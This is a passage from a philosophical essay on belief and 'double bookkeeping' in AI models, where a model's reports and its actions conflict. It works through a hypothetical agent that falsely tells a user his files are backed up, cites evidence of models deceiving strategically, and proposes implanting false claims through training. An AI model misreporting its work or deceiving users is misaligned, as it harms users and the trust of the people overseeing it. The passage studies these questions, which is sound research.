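If each instance of a model has its own beliefs, a statement from one run and an action from another may conflict only in the way two doctors' opinions can. The button game avoids this problem because the model still had its calculation in its context when it pressed the wrong button.

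Personas cause a similar difficulty. When Gemini says it is Qwen, it may be sincere if the persona holds that belief, but it may be pretending if only the network can have beliefs. Parnas and colleagues distinguish double bookkeeping from multiple personality, so a model that switched between personas with different beliefs would not be a good example of double bookkeeping.

An agent with a lasting written memory would be easier to study. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town that record their observations and plans as sentences and consult them when deciding what to do. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a sentence in such a memory is the best candidate for a belief because it affects what the agent says and does. If an agent kept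 a claim in its memory for weeks, repeated it when asked and never acted on it, that would be much better evidence of a lasting conflict than a single wrong move.

### Honesty when words and actions conflict

Suppose an agent tells its user that his files are backed up, but then avoids every step that would be risky without a backup. Whether the agent has been dishonest depends partly on what it believes.

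Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, assuming it is rational. Both the agent's report and its caution count as behaviour. If the best prediction comes from assuming that the agent believes there is no backup and wants the user to think there is one, it has lied. If no set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough, it has no definite belief about the backup, so it has neither lied nor spoken honestly.

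Dispositionalists would ask how the agent tends to speak, reason and act in many situations. If its dispositions are thoroughly mixed, it is a borderline believer and its report may be a borderline lie. On Schwitzgebel's version, an agent without conscious experience could never clearly lie, because it could never clearly believe the opposite of what it said. But its report could still be false and harm the user.

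Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is catching someone acting against what they assert, which is one reason they recommend studying agents. Double bookkeeping shows why this evidence is not enough. The man at lunch acts against his own accusation in front of the people he accuses, but this doesn't show that he is lying.

Another of their suggestions is more useful here. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden, may be deceiving its owner or may only have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers could test the agent in a similar way by varying whether the user can check for a backup. If the agent makes the false report only when the user cannot check, that would be much stronger evidence of deception than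 the conflict between its words and its caution.

### Other explanations of the gap

The model's poor play in the button game is best explained as a failure to carry out a known plan, since it played well once it no longer had to choose unfamiliar buttons. Sensitivity to wording is a better explanation when researchers ask for a report and an action in different ways. In the study of flawed science questions, for example, models noticed far more mistakes when asked to look for them. Wording had little effect on Smolin and Wilder's strongest model, so this explanation may matter less as models improve.

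Role-play is most plausible as an explanation when the prompt contains an unlikely story, but it doesn't explain why an agent in a plain text maze walks into a wall. Deliberate misreporting explains that case even less well, because the agent told the truth about the wall and gained nothing by hitting it. Smith and colleagues also observe that the models of 2025 reliably wrote out their intentions when they deceived strategically, but warn that later models may not.

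Researchers could test for double bookkeeping itself by training a model on documents that assert a plausible false claim, since models usually defend claims implanted this way. They could have the model assert the claim and then, in the same conversation, give it a task in which the claim and the truth call for different actions. They would have to repeat this in many settings, without any hint that the scenario is fictional. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the model would usually act on the false claim. But a model that kept insisting that cakes bake at 450°F while setting the oven to 350°F each time would have much in common with the man at lunch.
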